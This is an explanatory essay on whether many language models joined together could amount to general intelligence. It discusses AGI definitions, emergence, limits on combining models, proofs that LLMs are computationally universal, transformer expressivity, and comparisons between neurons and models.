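# Can many language models add up to general intelligence?

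## What it would mean for language models to add up to general intelligence

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, the range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Some researchers have proposed that many language models joined together could have this ability even if each one alone lacks it. The proposal is a form of the older idea that a mind can be made of parts that are not minds, as a brain is made of nerve cells. Engineers already join language models into larger systems, so they can test a version of the idea by measuring what such systems do.

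### Language models, agents and collections

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes language models as deep neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or token. A token is one item of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word, though it can stand for other things. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses the sliding puzzle in which a player arranges tiles numbered 1 to 15. The model's vocabulary has 17 tokens: the fifteen tiles, the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 tokens of each training sentence give the starting board, and a full stop marks a solved puzzle. Each token in between names the tile that slides into the gap, so a model that predicts one of these tokens is choosing the next move.

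A model's weights store what it has learned. They are the numbers (billions of them in large models) that turn the tokens it reads into a prediction. Training adjusts the weights, and developers normally freeze them afterwards, so using the model does not change it. The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. It must hold the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output. Text outside the window has no effect on the next prediction unless someone puts it back in. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, note that many current systems learn only during training or from what is in the context.

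An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a few lines of code. The surrounding software, or harness, runs the command and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes the next command. A model, or one running copy of it, is a component when it is part of a larger system. Several components joined by messages, shared memory or a controlling program make a collection. The orchestrator is the component or program that divides the work, assigns it and combines the results. Copies of one model all have the same weights, so a thousand of them contain no more learned knowledge than one. They differ only in the text in their context windows and the randomness in how they generate text.

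### What counts as general intelligence

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. According to Burnell and colleagues, Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that people could use in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The definition in that book also requires the system to be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

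Recent definitions measure general intelligence against a person, but differ over which person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and scores GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. Both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Those totals are now out of date, but the definition still matters for collections of models because it requires the breadth of one person, not the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people. A thousand specialist models could therefore hold more expertise than anyone alive and still fail if neither the models nor the software connecting them retained new information.

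Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would compare a system's scores with the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They consider a system to have a significant weakness if it falls below the human median in even one faculty. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, require the ability to perform any task that humans can routinely perform.

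*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to all definitions of this kind. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it cannot amount to generality, and that speed of adaptation to new tasks would be a better measure. This is a reasonable objection to the word "general", but it matters much less to the question of what many language models can add up to, because "as broad as a person" is a demanding and roughly measurable standard whatever one calls it.

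Burnell and colleagues think a collection of models can count as the thing that has the intelligence. Their framework describes what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. They recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They also point out that the human brain has modules. They admit that, with this approach, the intelligence testers credit to a model depends on its harness, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

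### Minsky's society of mind, and two different questions

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the classic statement of the idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He held that one can build a mind from many small parts, "each mindless by itself". He called these parts agents, but each does something simple that needs no thought, so his sense of the word is quite different from the one above.

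Minsky's main example came from a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand, which he and Seymour Papert had built to work with children's blocks. An agent named Builder makes towers by calling on other agents, such as one that adds a block to the top, and these call on agents that find, grasp and move a block. Builder appears from outside to know how to build, but inside there are only switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky called it an "agency" when seen from outside and an "agent" when seen from inside, and he located the skill in the way the parts are connected.

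He required the theorist to check at every step that no agent is itself intelligent. Otherwise the theory resembles the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside. Whenever an agent does something complicated, the theorist must replace it with a society of simpler ones.

Language models break that rule, so the old idea now covers two questions. Minsky asked how intelligence can come from parts that have none. Engineers mostly ask whether parts that can already do a great deal can make up for one another's gaps. Combining such parts might produce a general intelligence, but it would not explain the origin of intelligence, since most of it was already in the parts.

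The strongest models of late 2026 are capable parts with gaps. Models of this generation win gold medals at programming contests and contribute to research mathematics, but they are less reliable on some elementary tasks. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly at a single attempt, and they solved every family when given several attempts and credit for one success. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on all four runs, they averaged 85.8%.

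Researchers call this pattern jagged intelligence, a term that Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, introduced in 2024. In an example from the Indian Express article *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, an engineer told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they advised him to walk.

Kelly and colleagues included a prompt only if at least one of five calibration models had failed on it, so their scores do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. They do show that the top models could usually find the right answer to these prompts but did not find it every time. A second copy might catch that kind of failure, though it seems less likely to help with pictures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

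### Weak and strong emergence

People who expect more from a collection than from its members often use the word emergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emergent Properties* describes the general notion as combining dependence and autonomy, meaning that the whole depends on its parts but has a character of its own. In the sciences, the usual starting point is *More Is Different*, a short essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them. He argued that large aggregates have new properties at each level of complexity, and that understanding these properties takes research as fundamental as any other. His most telling example is superconductivity, which physicists explained only 30 years after they had all the laws they needed.

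*Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) distinguishes weak from strong emergence. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and strongly emergent if no one could deduce it, even in principle, from the truths about the parts. For example, the Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Few people who read its rules would expect gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid, but gliders can be calculated from the rules and the starting position, so they are only weakly emergent. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence.

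The engineering question requires only weak emergence. A collection of language models is a set of programs. Given the weights, the inputs and the random numbers, one could in principle compute every output step by step, so nothing it does on a test can be strongly emergent. Whether such a system would be conscious is a separate question that doesn't affect its test scores. Weak emergence can still make the whole hard to predict from its parts. Anderson expected synthesis, the step from parts to whole, to be "all but impossible" in complex cases, but thought analysis of a finished whole could be fruitful. For language models, this means that nobody should expect to infer a collection's abilities from its members' scores, and that someone has to build and run the collection to find out what it can do.

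Emergence can also mean too little. If it required only that the whole have some property that the parts lack, Chalmers remarks, filing cabinets and decks of cards would qualify. The philosopher Mark Bedau treats a nominal kind of emergence as separate from the weak and strong kinds. Chalmers comes closer, though by his own account not all the way, with a definition that asks for complex, interesting behaviour from simple mechanisms combined in simple ways. This leaves out an ordinary business program, whose complexity a programmer put there. Many collections of language models are closer to the business program than to the Game of Life, because an engineer wrote down who does what and in which order. (The sudden abilities that some researchers report in larger single models are a separate use of the word.)

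### Four ways of combining models

In voting, several components answer the same question and the system takes the most common answer. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) describes voting among distinct models. In another version, called self-consistency, one model answers the question many times and the system takes its most common answer.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves a limit on every method that combines models by picking one of their answers. Let β be the share of questions that all the models get wrong. Picking can then be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, so it can beat the best model by at most that model's error rate minus β. Suppose the best model misses 15 questions in 100, and all the other models miss the same 10 of those 15. Even perfect picking then gains at most five points, however many models there are. The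 possible gain therefore depends on how correlated the models' errors are, that is, how much they fall on the same questions.

In decomposition, components solve separate pieces of a task, as when family members each clean one room of a house. The limit on picking does not apply, because the assembled result may be one that no single component produced. However, each component has access to only part of the problem and depends on the others' outputs.

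A collection can also assign work to specialists, using either a small router that chooses one model per question or an orchestrator that hands out roles. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) separates the effect of assigning specialists from the effect of splitting a task. One condition gives a programming task to a strong model in a single call. Another divides the task among a planner, a coder and a reviewer, all played by the same model, so that any difference comes from the division. A second comparison keeps the three roles fixed but replaces the planner and reviewer with a cheaper model, which isolates the effect of which model fills each role. The paper also compares this mixed team with the cheap model alone and with a router that sends each task to one of the two models.

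Finally, agents can trade or organise themselves with nobody in charge of the whole, as neighbours do when they swap babysitting for bicycle repairs. Software agents could find partners, buy services and form lasting groups. Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork hypothesis, that general intelligence may first appear spread across many agents, relies largely on such arrangements.

### The equal-cost test

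For any of these arrangements, we can ask what the collection can do that its best member cannot do with the same resources, and over how wide a range of tasks.

A collection of models has to be compared with its best member, because a collection that beats its average member may only be passing the work to its strongest one. Both sides also have to use the same amount of computation, because a single model improves when it gets more. It can reason at greater length, or answer twenty times and take a vote. If a team of five models beats one short answer from a single model, it may be because the team used more computation. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) observes that many multi-agent systems have been compared mainly with single-agent prompting, not with other ways of delegating the work.

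How well multi-agent systems appear to perform depends on what they are compared with. In one set of comparisons that *PACE* (2026) re-analyses, they did better than a model that reasons once in 42% of cases, and better than self-consistency in 25%. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to the multi-agent systems, because the source published only the best self-consistency scores. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) lets both sides use the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning, and finds that a single agent matches or beats multi-agent systems on questions that require linking several facts.

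A claim of equal cost has to specify the measure, such as tokens or dollars, because a team of cheap models may use more tokens than one expensive model and still cost fewer dollars. Small differences in score also call for caution. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites an estimate that scores on one coding benchmark vary by 1 to 1.5% just because the test is small.

A collection of models can outperform a single model at a similar cost. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) discusses a task in which several investors' transactions are embedded in long tables of prices. GPT-5 with self-consistency scored 57.0 and cost 478.40 dollars. Experts then divided the work among separate components that extracted and calculated each investor's figures, and the score rose to 96.5 for 554.82 dollars. The extra 16% of spending is unlikely to account for a gain of that size. The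 same design raised the score of a weaker open model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 26.1 to 36.1, but raised GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. So the gain depended on how good the components already were. It also depended on people who understood the task well enough to divide it. Minsky's warning about the man inside the machine applies again here, because some of the intelligence in the result came from those people.

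That success also covers only one kind of task. Tomašev and colleagues would call a network generally intelligent only if it routinely solved tasks that no member could solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to meet a general standard. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades generality in a similar way. An agent succeeds in several domains at the third level, in most domains of human cognition at the fourth, and in all of them at the fifth.

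Krakauer and colleagues would not accept even a long list of successes as sufficient. They argue that intelligence lies in using a few ideas to solve many problems, and that a gifted mathematician is not a vast assemblage of calculators. On their view, a collection that needs a new expert design for each new task has gained capability but not intelligence. Their point matters in practice even if one rejects their definition, because general intelligence as ordinarily defined includes learning to do new tasks, and a system that needs an engineer each time has not learned them.

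## A language model made to run any program

The most general argument for building a mind out of language models comes from the theory of computation. Very simple parts, wired together in large enough numbers, can carry out any computation, and researchers have shown that real language models can serve as such parts. So if what a mind does is a computation, some large collection of language models can do it too, though this conclusion is much weaker than it sounds.

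### Adding two numbers with logic gates

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts modelled the nervous system as a network of simple logical elements. In the usual modern form, each element multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Real nerve cells do much more. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these elements can perform every logical function.

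Henry Sheffer proved in 1913 that a single operation, NAND, can express every other logical operation, so one kind of element is enough. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only if both are 1. Sending the same signal to both inputs, for example, gives NOT. A McCulloch-Pitts element acts as a NAND gate if both inputs have a weight of −1 and the threshold is −1.5, because the total falls below the threshold only when both inputs are 1. The NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0, can also express every other logical operation. Engineers built the Apollo Guidance Computer entirely from NOR gates, about 5,600 of them in the later versions.

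A language model can act as a NAND gate if it is prompted to answer 0 when two given digits are both 1 and to answer 1 otherwise. A small program copies each answer into the prompts that use it. These gates can add binary numbers, for example. A full adder adds one column at a time, taking the digits A and B and the carry from the previous column, and producing a sum digit and a new carry. This requires nine NAND gates. The table shows each gate's step in adding 1 + 1 with no carry coming in.

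| Gate | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0 |
| 2 | A and gate 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B and gate 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Gates 2 and 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Gate 4 and the incoming carry | 1 |
| 6 | Gates 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 7 | The incoming carry and gate 5 | 1 |
| 8 (sum digit) | Gates 6 and 7 | 0 |
| 9 (new carry) | Gates 1 and 5 | 1 |

A sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1 make 10, which is binary for two. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes 32 of these adders, or 288 model calls, and one wrong answer can spoil the total. Running extra copies of the model in parallel speeds this up, but each column needs the carry from the one before, so 68 of the calls must still run one after another.

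None of the 288 calls does any addition. The ability to add lies in the wiring, just as Minsky attributed his Builder's skill to the connections between its agents. But whoever designed the wiring already knew how to add. The collection also fails the equal-cost test badly, because one copy of a current model could do the sum in a single call or write a line of code to do it.

### One model with an external memory

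A circuit of gates handles inputs of one fixed size. To run any program, a machine must also be able to repeat steps and use as much memory as the program needs. Alan Turing's model of such a machine has a controller with a finite number of states and an unlimited tape of cells. At each step the controller reads the symbol in the current cell. That symbol and the controller's state determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one cell left or right, and which state it enters next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a suitable description of it on the tape. According to the Church-Turing thesis, it can therefore carry out any computation that any mechanism can. Computer scientists call a device universal, or Turing complete, if it can imitate a universal Turing machine.

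A language model alone cannot run every program, because it can take in only a bounded number of tokens. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) added an external memory to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without changing the weights. The model served as the processor of a small computer, and a dictionary linking names to stored values served as its memory. In each cycle, a short program fetched the next prompt from a fixed place in memory, inserted any stored values the prompt referred to, and sent it to the model. The program then searched the output for instructions, such as a new value for a tape cell, and updated the memory. Schuurmans restricted this program to simple pattern matching so that the ability to run any program would not come from the code around the model.

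He had the system imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols, and wrote one prompt for each state. In state A, for instance, the machine leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right. It then enters state B if the symbol was 0 and stays in A if it was 1. The prompt for state A gives this rule as an "if, then" statement after a series of worked examples.

To verify the system, Schuurmans set the model to always give its most probable output and tested it on all 29 prompts it could receive. (Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols.) The model gave the correct output for every prompt. If every possible step is correct, a run of any length is correct too.

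The proof therefore holds for a real model with frozen weights, but it uses only a tiny part of the model's behaviour, equivalent to a table with 29 entries. Schuurmans reports that the model's behaviour was brittle and that the method did not work with every model he considered. He could not get reliable results from "if, then, else" statements, so the prompts use only "if, then". A universal machine with fewer states needed three conditions per state, and he could not make it work without awkward additions.

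### The same result without the added memory

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the dictionary, which was arguably responsible for much of the earlier result, and used the text itself as memory. A language model normally continues a text from its end. In their scheme, the model reads two symbols at the front of the text and adds its output at the end, and the reading window then moves forward by one symbol. The text works as a queue, in which symbols leave the front and rejoin at the back, sometimes altered. Machines of this kind are called Lag systems, and computer scientists have known since 1963 that they can be universal.

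Schuurmans and colleagues converted the same 15-state machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Each rule gives the output for one pair of symbols. A symbol combines the content of a tape cell, a marker that helps to move the machine's position and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's state. They put all the rules into a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, made its output deterministic and tested every rule. The model applied all 2,027 correctly. Sixteen of the rules add two symbols to the text instead of one. Without them, the text could never grow and the system would not be universal.

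It is debatable whether this eliminates external memory. The method no longer uses the dictionary or pattern matching, but the text can grow arbitrarily long while the model processes only two symbols at a time, so ordinary software must still store the rest and move the window.

It is also extremely slow. If the text is n symbols long, one simulated step to the left takes 2n model calls, and one step to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, a step to the left takes 200 calls and a step to the right takes 980,400. A universal machine also usually takes many steps to imitate one step of the program it is running. The slowness doesn't affect the proof, which concerns only what is possible, but it matters for using the result in practice.

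A system can also be universal without intelligent parts. Schuurmans and colleagues show that a 4-gram model, which is a table that gives the next token for each combination of three preceding tokens, could replace Gemini. They conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly universal before any training, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. If they are right, universality cannot explain why a trained model is more useful than an untrained one.

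Both demonstrations use a single model that software calls repeatedly. More copies might finish some computations sooner, but they would not let the system compute anything new. Universality is therefore not a reason to prefer many models to one.

### What intermediate steps add

Theorists have also studied what a model can compute when it answers immediately, and how much it gains from first writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens in parallel, and a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from other positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that theorists compare transformers to circuits of fixed depth because this structure makes them similar.

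Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s is in TC⁰. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that some simple-looking problems are not, such as deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a route between two given points. The rough reason is that a larger network may need a longer sequence of steps, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

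*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that letting a transformer write intermediate tokens before it answers increases what it can compute, by an amount that depends on how many tokens it writes.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, which need working memory proportional to log n at most |
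| Proportional to n | All regular languages (patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise), but nothing that needs more memory than an amount proportional to n |
| Polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

In their main construction, a transformer imitates t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens, because each token can record where the computation has got to. That takes far less computation than the 980,400 calls above, but here the theorist chooses the weights to suit the task. The construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture, and it lets the precision of the numbers increase slowly with the length of the text. Assumptions about precision can change the result. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models,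 notes that a well-known proof of Turing completeness assumed infinite precision, and that standard transformers with finite precision are not Turing complete. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical.

Suppose that a collection makes a polynomial number of model calls and that its controlling program also runs in polynomial time. An ordinary computer could then run the whole system in polynomial time, so every problem the system solves is in P. By the last row of the table, some single transformer could solve the same problem by writing enough intermediate tokens, though it might need different weights. In this idealised setting, sending messages to one another therefore doesn't let models solve more problems. It may still make them faster or more reliable, but the theory of universality does not cover that.

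### Finding the program

If the mind is computable, some program would make a collection of language models do what a mind does, but the argument from universality provides no way to find that program. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) raises this objection to debates over whether transformers must be Turing complete to reach general intelligence. Those debates cover what a network can express but not what it can learn through training. For example, recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one input to the next, have been known since the 1990s to be Turing complete. But the training signal can vanish before a network learns some functions, so the recurrent networks that training can produce may not be Turing complete.

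Being able to express more functions can even make learning harder. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) considers the class of all computable functions that answer yes or no. A class is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a learner with enough examples will very probably find a rule that makes few errors, whatever the distribution of the examples. Over an infinite set of inputs, this class is not PAC-learnable. Along with the right program for every computable task, it contains infinitely many programs that give the same answers on all the examples so far but different answers on the next one.

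Gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error, has a related limit. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) demonstrates it with parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. Ordinary neural networks of modest size can express all of these functions, but gradient descent cannot learn every one of them in a polynomial number of steps. This is a worst-case result, and most functions may still be easy to learn. The proof also does not cover the stochastic methods that developers normally use, so it does not show that training a language model to do any particular thing will fail.

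*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that much of the theory of transformers still concerns what they can express. One exception, *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* by Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), bears directly on Merrill and Sabharwal's results. They ask whether a transformer that has learned from short chains of thought will continue correctly on longer ones. Under an idealised model of learning, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding word order, they can guarantee this only for problems in TC⁰, so by this stricter standard chains of thought no longer take the transformer beyond the first row of the table.

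The gain comes back if the vocabulary can grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues give every cell of the simulated tape a unique label, or signpost, and have the chain of thought record each change in a cell's value. The transformer can then work out a cell's current value by counting the changes. They prove that, with this format, the transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine.

Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. They trained small transformers on sequences of up to 30 or 50 tokens and tested them on sequences up to twice as long. When the task was to decide whether a string has an even number of 1s, models trained on ordinary chains of thought failed at the longer lengths, while those trained to record changes still worked at double the training length. On a task of tracking objects through a series of rearrangements, models trained with signposts alone worked at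 up to 1.7 times the training length. Adding signposts to the prompt also generally helped three larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B, without further training.

Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how ordinary gradient descent could achieve this reliably. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) similarly concludes that transformers need the right training data to learn an algorithm for deciding which points in a network are connected. Kraus and colleagues also used their knowledge of the algorithm to choose a helpful format for their experiments. They say this is hard for real-world problems, where it isn't obvious what the Turing machine would look like; a mind is an extreme case of such a problem.

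### Parts that already know a great deal

Even if we had the program, we would still have to explain why its parts should be language models. A standard NAND gate consists of four transistors. Flan-U-PaLM performs roughly a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one token, on chips full of such gates. That hardware is already universal, apart from its limited memory. If universality were enough to make a mind, a much larger Apollo Guidance Computer could be one without any language models.

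The best reply is that language models already contain a great deal of knowledge, so the program that joins them could be much shorter. Schuurmans and colleagues point towards this in their conclusion, where they write that a language model has no less computational power than a classical computer, and that people can often get useful results from it without writing an algorithm or even fully formalising the problem. A program for a collection of language models could include the instruction "find the weakest step in this proof", which would take an enormous number of NAND gates to implement.

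The theory of program length helps explain why this reply has force. Translating a program from one universal language to another adds at most a fixed amount to its length, which is the length of an interpreter. That amount matters in engineering, even though proofs of universality can ignore it. Here the interpreter is the model, whose billions of weights took a great deal of data and computation to find. People only need to write a page of instructions if that page can draw on all those weights.

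This argument is separate from universality because it depends on what the parts have learned, and even a 4-gram table that has learned almost nothing is universal. The two Schuurmans demonstrations do not support it, because they use very large models only to reproduce small tables of rules. Better evidence comes from systems in which a short program joins capable parts. In the investors' task described earlier, dividing the work helped GPT-5 a great deal and GPT-4o hardly at all, roughly as one would expect if a short program works only when the parts are good enough. But experts wrote that program for one kind of task. A generally intelligent collection would need a program that also handled tasks its authors had not foreseen, or models that could write a new program for each one. The theory of computation does not rule out either, but it gives no reason to think that today's models are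 close to either.

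## A brain cell compared with a language model

The theory of computation shows that simple parts could carry out whatever a mind computes, but it offers no example of parts that have done so. The brain is such an example, and people often use it to argue for collections of language models. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. No neuron (nerve cell) is intelligent.
2. A human brain consists of neurons, and it is intelligent.
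3. So a collection can be intelligent even if none of its parts is.
4. So a collection of language models could be generally intelligent even if none of the models is.

The first three steps are sound. Brains also contain other kinds of cells, but those are not intelligent either. Step 3 refutes the common objection that a collection of models must lack general intelligence because each model lacks it.

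Step 4 follows only in a weak sense. The brain shows that some arrangement of some parts is intelligent, but not that language models are suitable parts or that messages and controlling programs are a suitable arrangement. Having many of the right parts is not enough either. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has roughly four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex. Yet some people born without a cerebellum live fairly ordinary lives, though they usually learn to walk and talk late.

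In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the billion people of China linked by two-way radios to one another and to an artificial body. Each person follows a few simple rules, and for an hour the nation as a whole runs the same program as a human mind. (In later versions, each person usually plays the part of one neuron.) Block doubted that the nation would have any conscious experience. The story assumes that the body behaves like a person, so it is not evidence that a collection can't be competent.

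### How complicated one neuron is

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses, most of which are on its fine branches, called dendrites. If the combined effect at the cell body is strong enough, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels along its axon to other cells. The McCulloch-Pitts element in the previous section reduces this to a weighted sum and a threshold.

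In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) investigated how large an artificial neural network must be to predict accurately when a single brain cell will fire. They used a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. Pyramidal cells are the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex. They fed random spikes into the simulated cell's synapses and recorded its output, then trained artificial neural networks to predict from the same input whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

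They evaluated the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. A perfect AUC is 1.

| Simulated cell | Network that imitated it well | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple "integrate and fire" neuron, which sums its inputs and fires at a threshold | One hidden unit | 0.997 |
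| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Complete layer 5 cell | Seven layers of 128 channels each | 0.991 |

Most of the complexity comes from NMDA receptors, as the second row shows. These are molecules at the synapse that let current through only if a chemical signal arrives while the local voltage is already raised. The effect of one input therefore depends on the activity of its neighbours on the same branch, which a plain sum cannot express. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to match it. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the complete cell needs five to eight layers.

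Beniaguev and colleagues point out that these depths are upper bounds, because a smaller network might exist that their training did not find. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a much smaller one, an artificial unit based on a cortical neuron. It needed a few thousand parameters to match the spikes of a detailed layer 5 model, while the earlier kind of network needed millions.

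### Human neurons and exclusive-or

Human neurons seem to be harder to imitate than rat neurons. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues simulated 12 pyramidal cells from each species. They imitated every cell with a three-layer network and used the network's errors to measure the cell's complexity. On their index, where 0 means a nearly perfect imitation and 1 a poor one, the human cells averaged 0.380 and the rat cells 0.224. The simplest human cell (0.315) was more complex than the most complex rat cell (0.251), according to the published study's data page, *FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face.

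The index magnifies small differences, however. The typical rat cell's index of 0.224 corresponds to an AUC of 0.997, which means the network put about 3 in 1,000 pairs of milliseconds in the wrong order. The typical human cell's index of 0.380 corresponds to an AUC of 0.994, or about 6 in 1,000. The total area of the dendrites alone accounted for 74% of the variance in the index. Differences in synapses also contributed to the gap between the species, which shrank but did not close when Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses.

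AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, a press release from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, presents these results as a possible explanation of human cognitive abilities. This claim goes well beyond the experiment, which measured how hard 24 simulated cells are to imitate and compared human cells only with rat cells.

No single McCulloch-Pitts element can compute exclusive-or, the operation that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The element must not fire when both inputs are 0, so its threshold must be above zero. Each input alone must reach that threshold, so the two together exceed it, and the element fires when it should output 0. The adder in the previous section needed its first four gates to compute exclusive-or for the digits A and B.

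Albert Gidon and colleagues found a way for part of one human neuron to compute exclusive-or, according to the review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025). They recorded a kind of dendritic spike that is largest when the input just reaches the threshold and weaker when the input is stronger. In their simulation, a dendrite with these spikes responded to either of two inputs but not to both together. The cell body behaved more like an OR gate, so the dendrite's exclusive-or need not show up in the cell's output.

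### How much a simpler model captures

Other work suggests that a neuron is usually simpler than these results imply. In *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023) simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They gave it input like that it might receive as an animal runs round a circular track. A two-layer model explained 96% of the variance in the cell body's voltage below the firing threshold, about as much as deep networks did.

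The missing 4% was important because the simple models failed to predict small spikes that begin in the dendrites, and these spikes had a disproportionate influence on when the cell fired. Kim and colleagues also found that an AUC-type measure could not distinguish a prediction that used these spikes from one that ignored them, because most milliseconds contain no spike and are easy to get right. The two studies above rely on such a measure, which is a reason to be cautious about them.

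It is also uncertain how often living brains use all this machinery. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi, 2023) reports that early tissue studies and simulations suggested that dendritic branches work quite independently, but that isolated events in single branches are much rarer than expected in recent recordings from living animals.

So imitating one neuron may take a few thousand parameters or a few million, depending on how close the imitation needs to be. A network of either size is nowhere near intelligent, so neither estimate undermines the first premise of the argument. But Llama 3.3 70B, a medium-sized open language model, has 70 billion parameters, thousands of times the larger estimate and millions of times the smaller one.

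### Units and connections

The human cortex, however, has far more parts than a typical collection of language models. Shapira and colleagues put its number of neurons at about 16 billion, and each neuron receives thousands of inputs. Assuming roughly 5,000 synapses per neuron, that makes about 80 trillion connections. Collections of language models typically have between two and a few hundred components, many of which communicate only with the orchestrator.

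If an engineer connected every model to every other in both directions, a thousand models would have 999,000 one-way links, and it would take about nine million models to reach 80 trillion. The models could not use that many links, though, because reading a 200-token message from each of 5,000 others would fill a model's million-token context window before it did any work.

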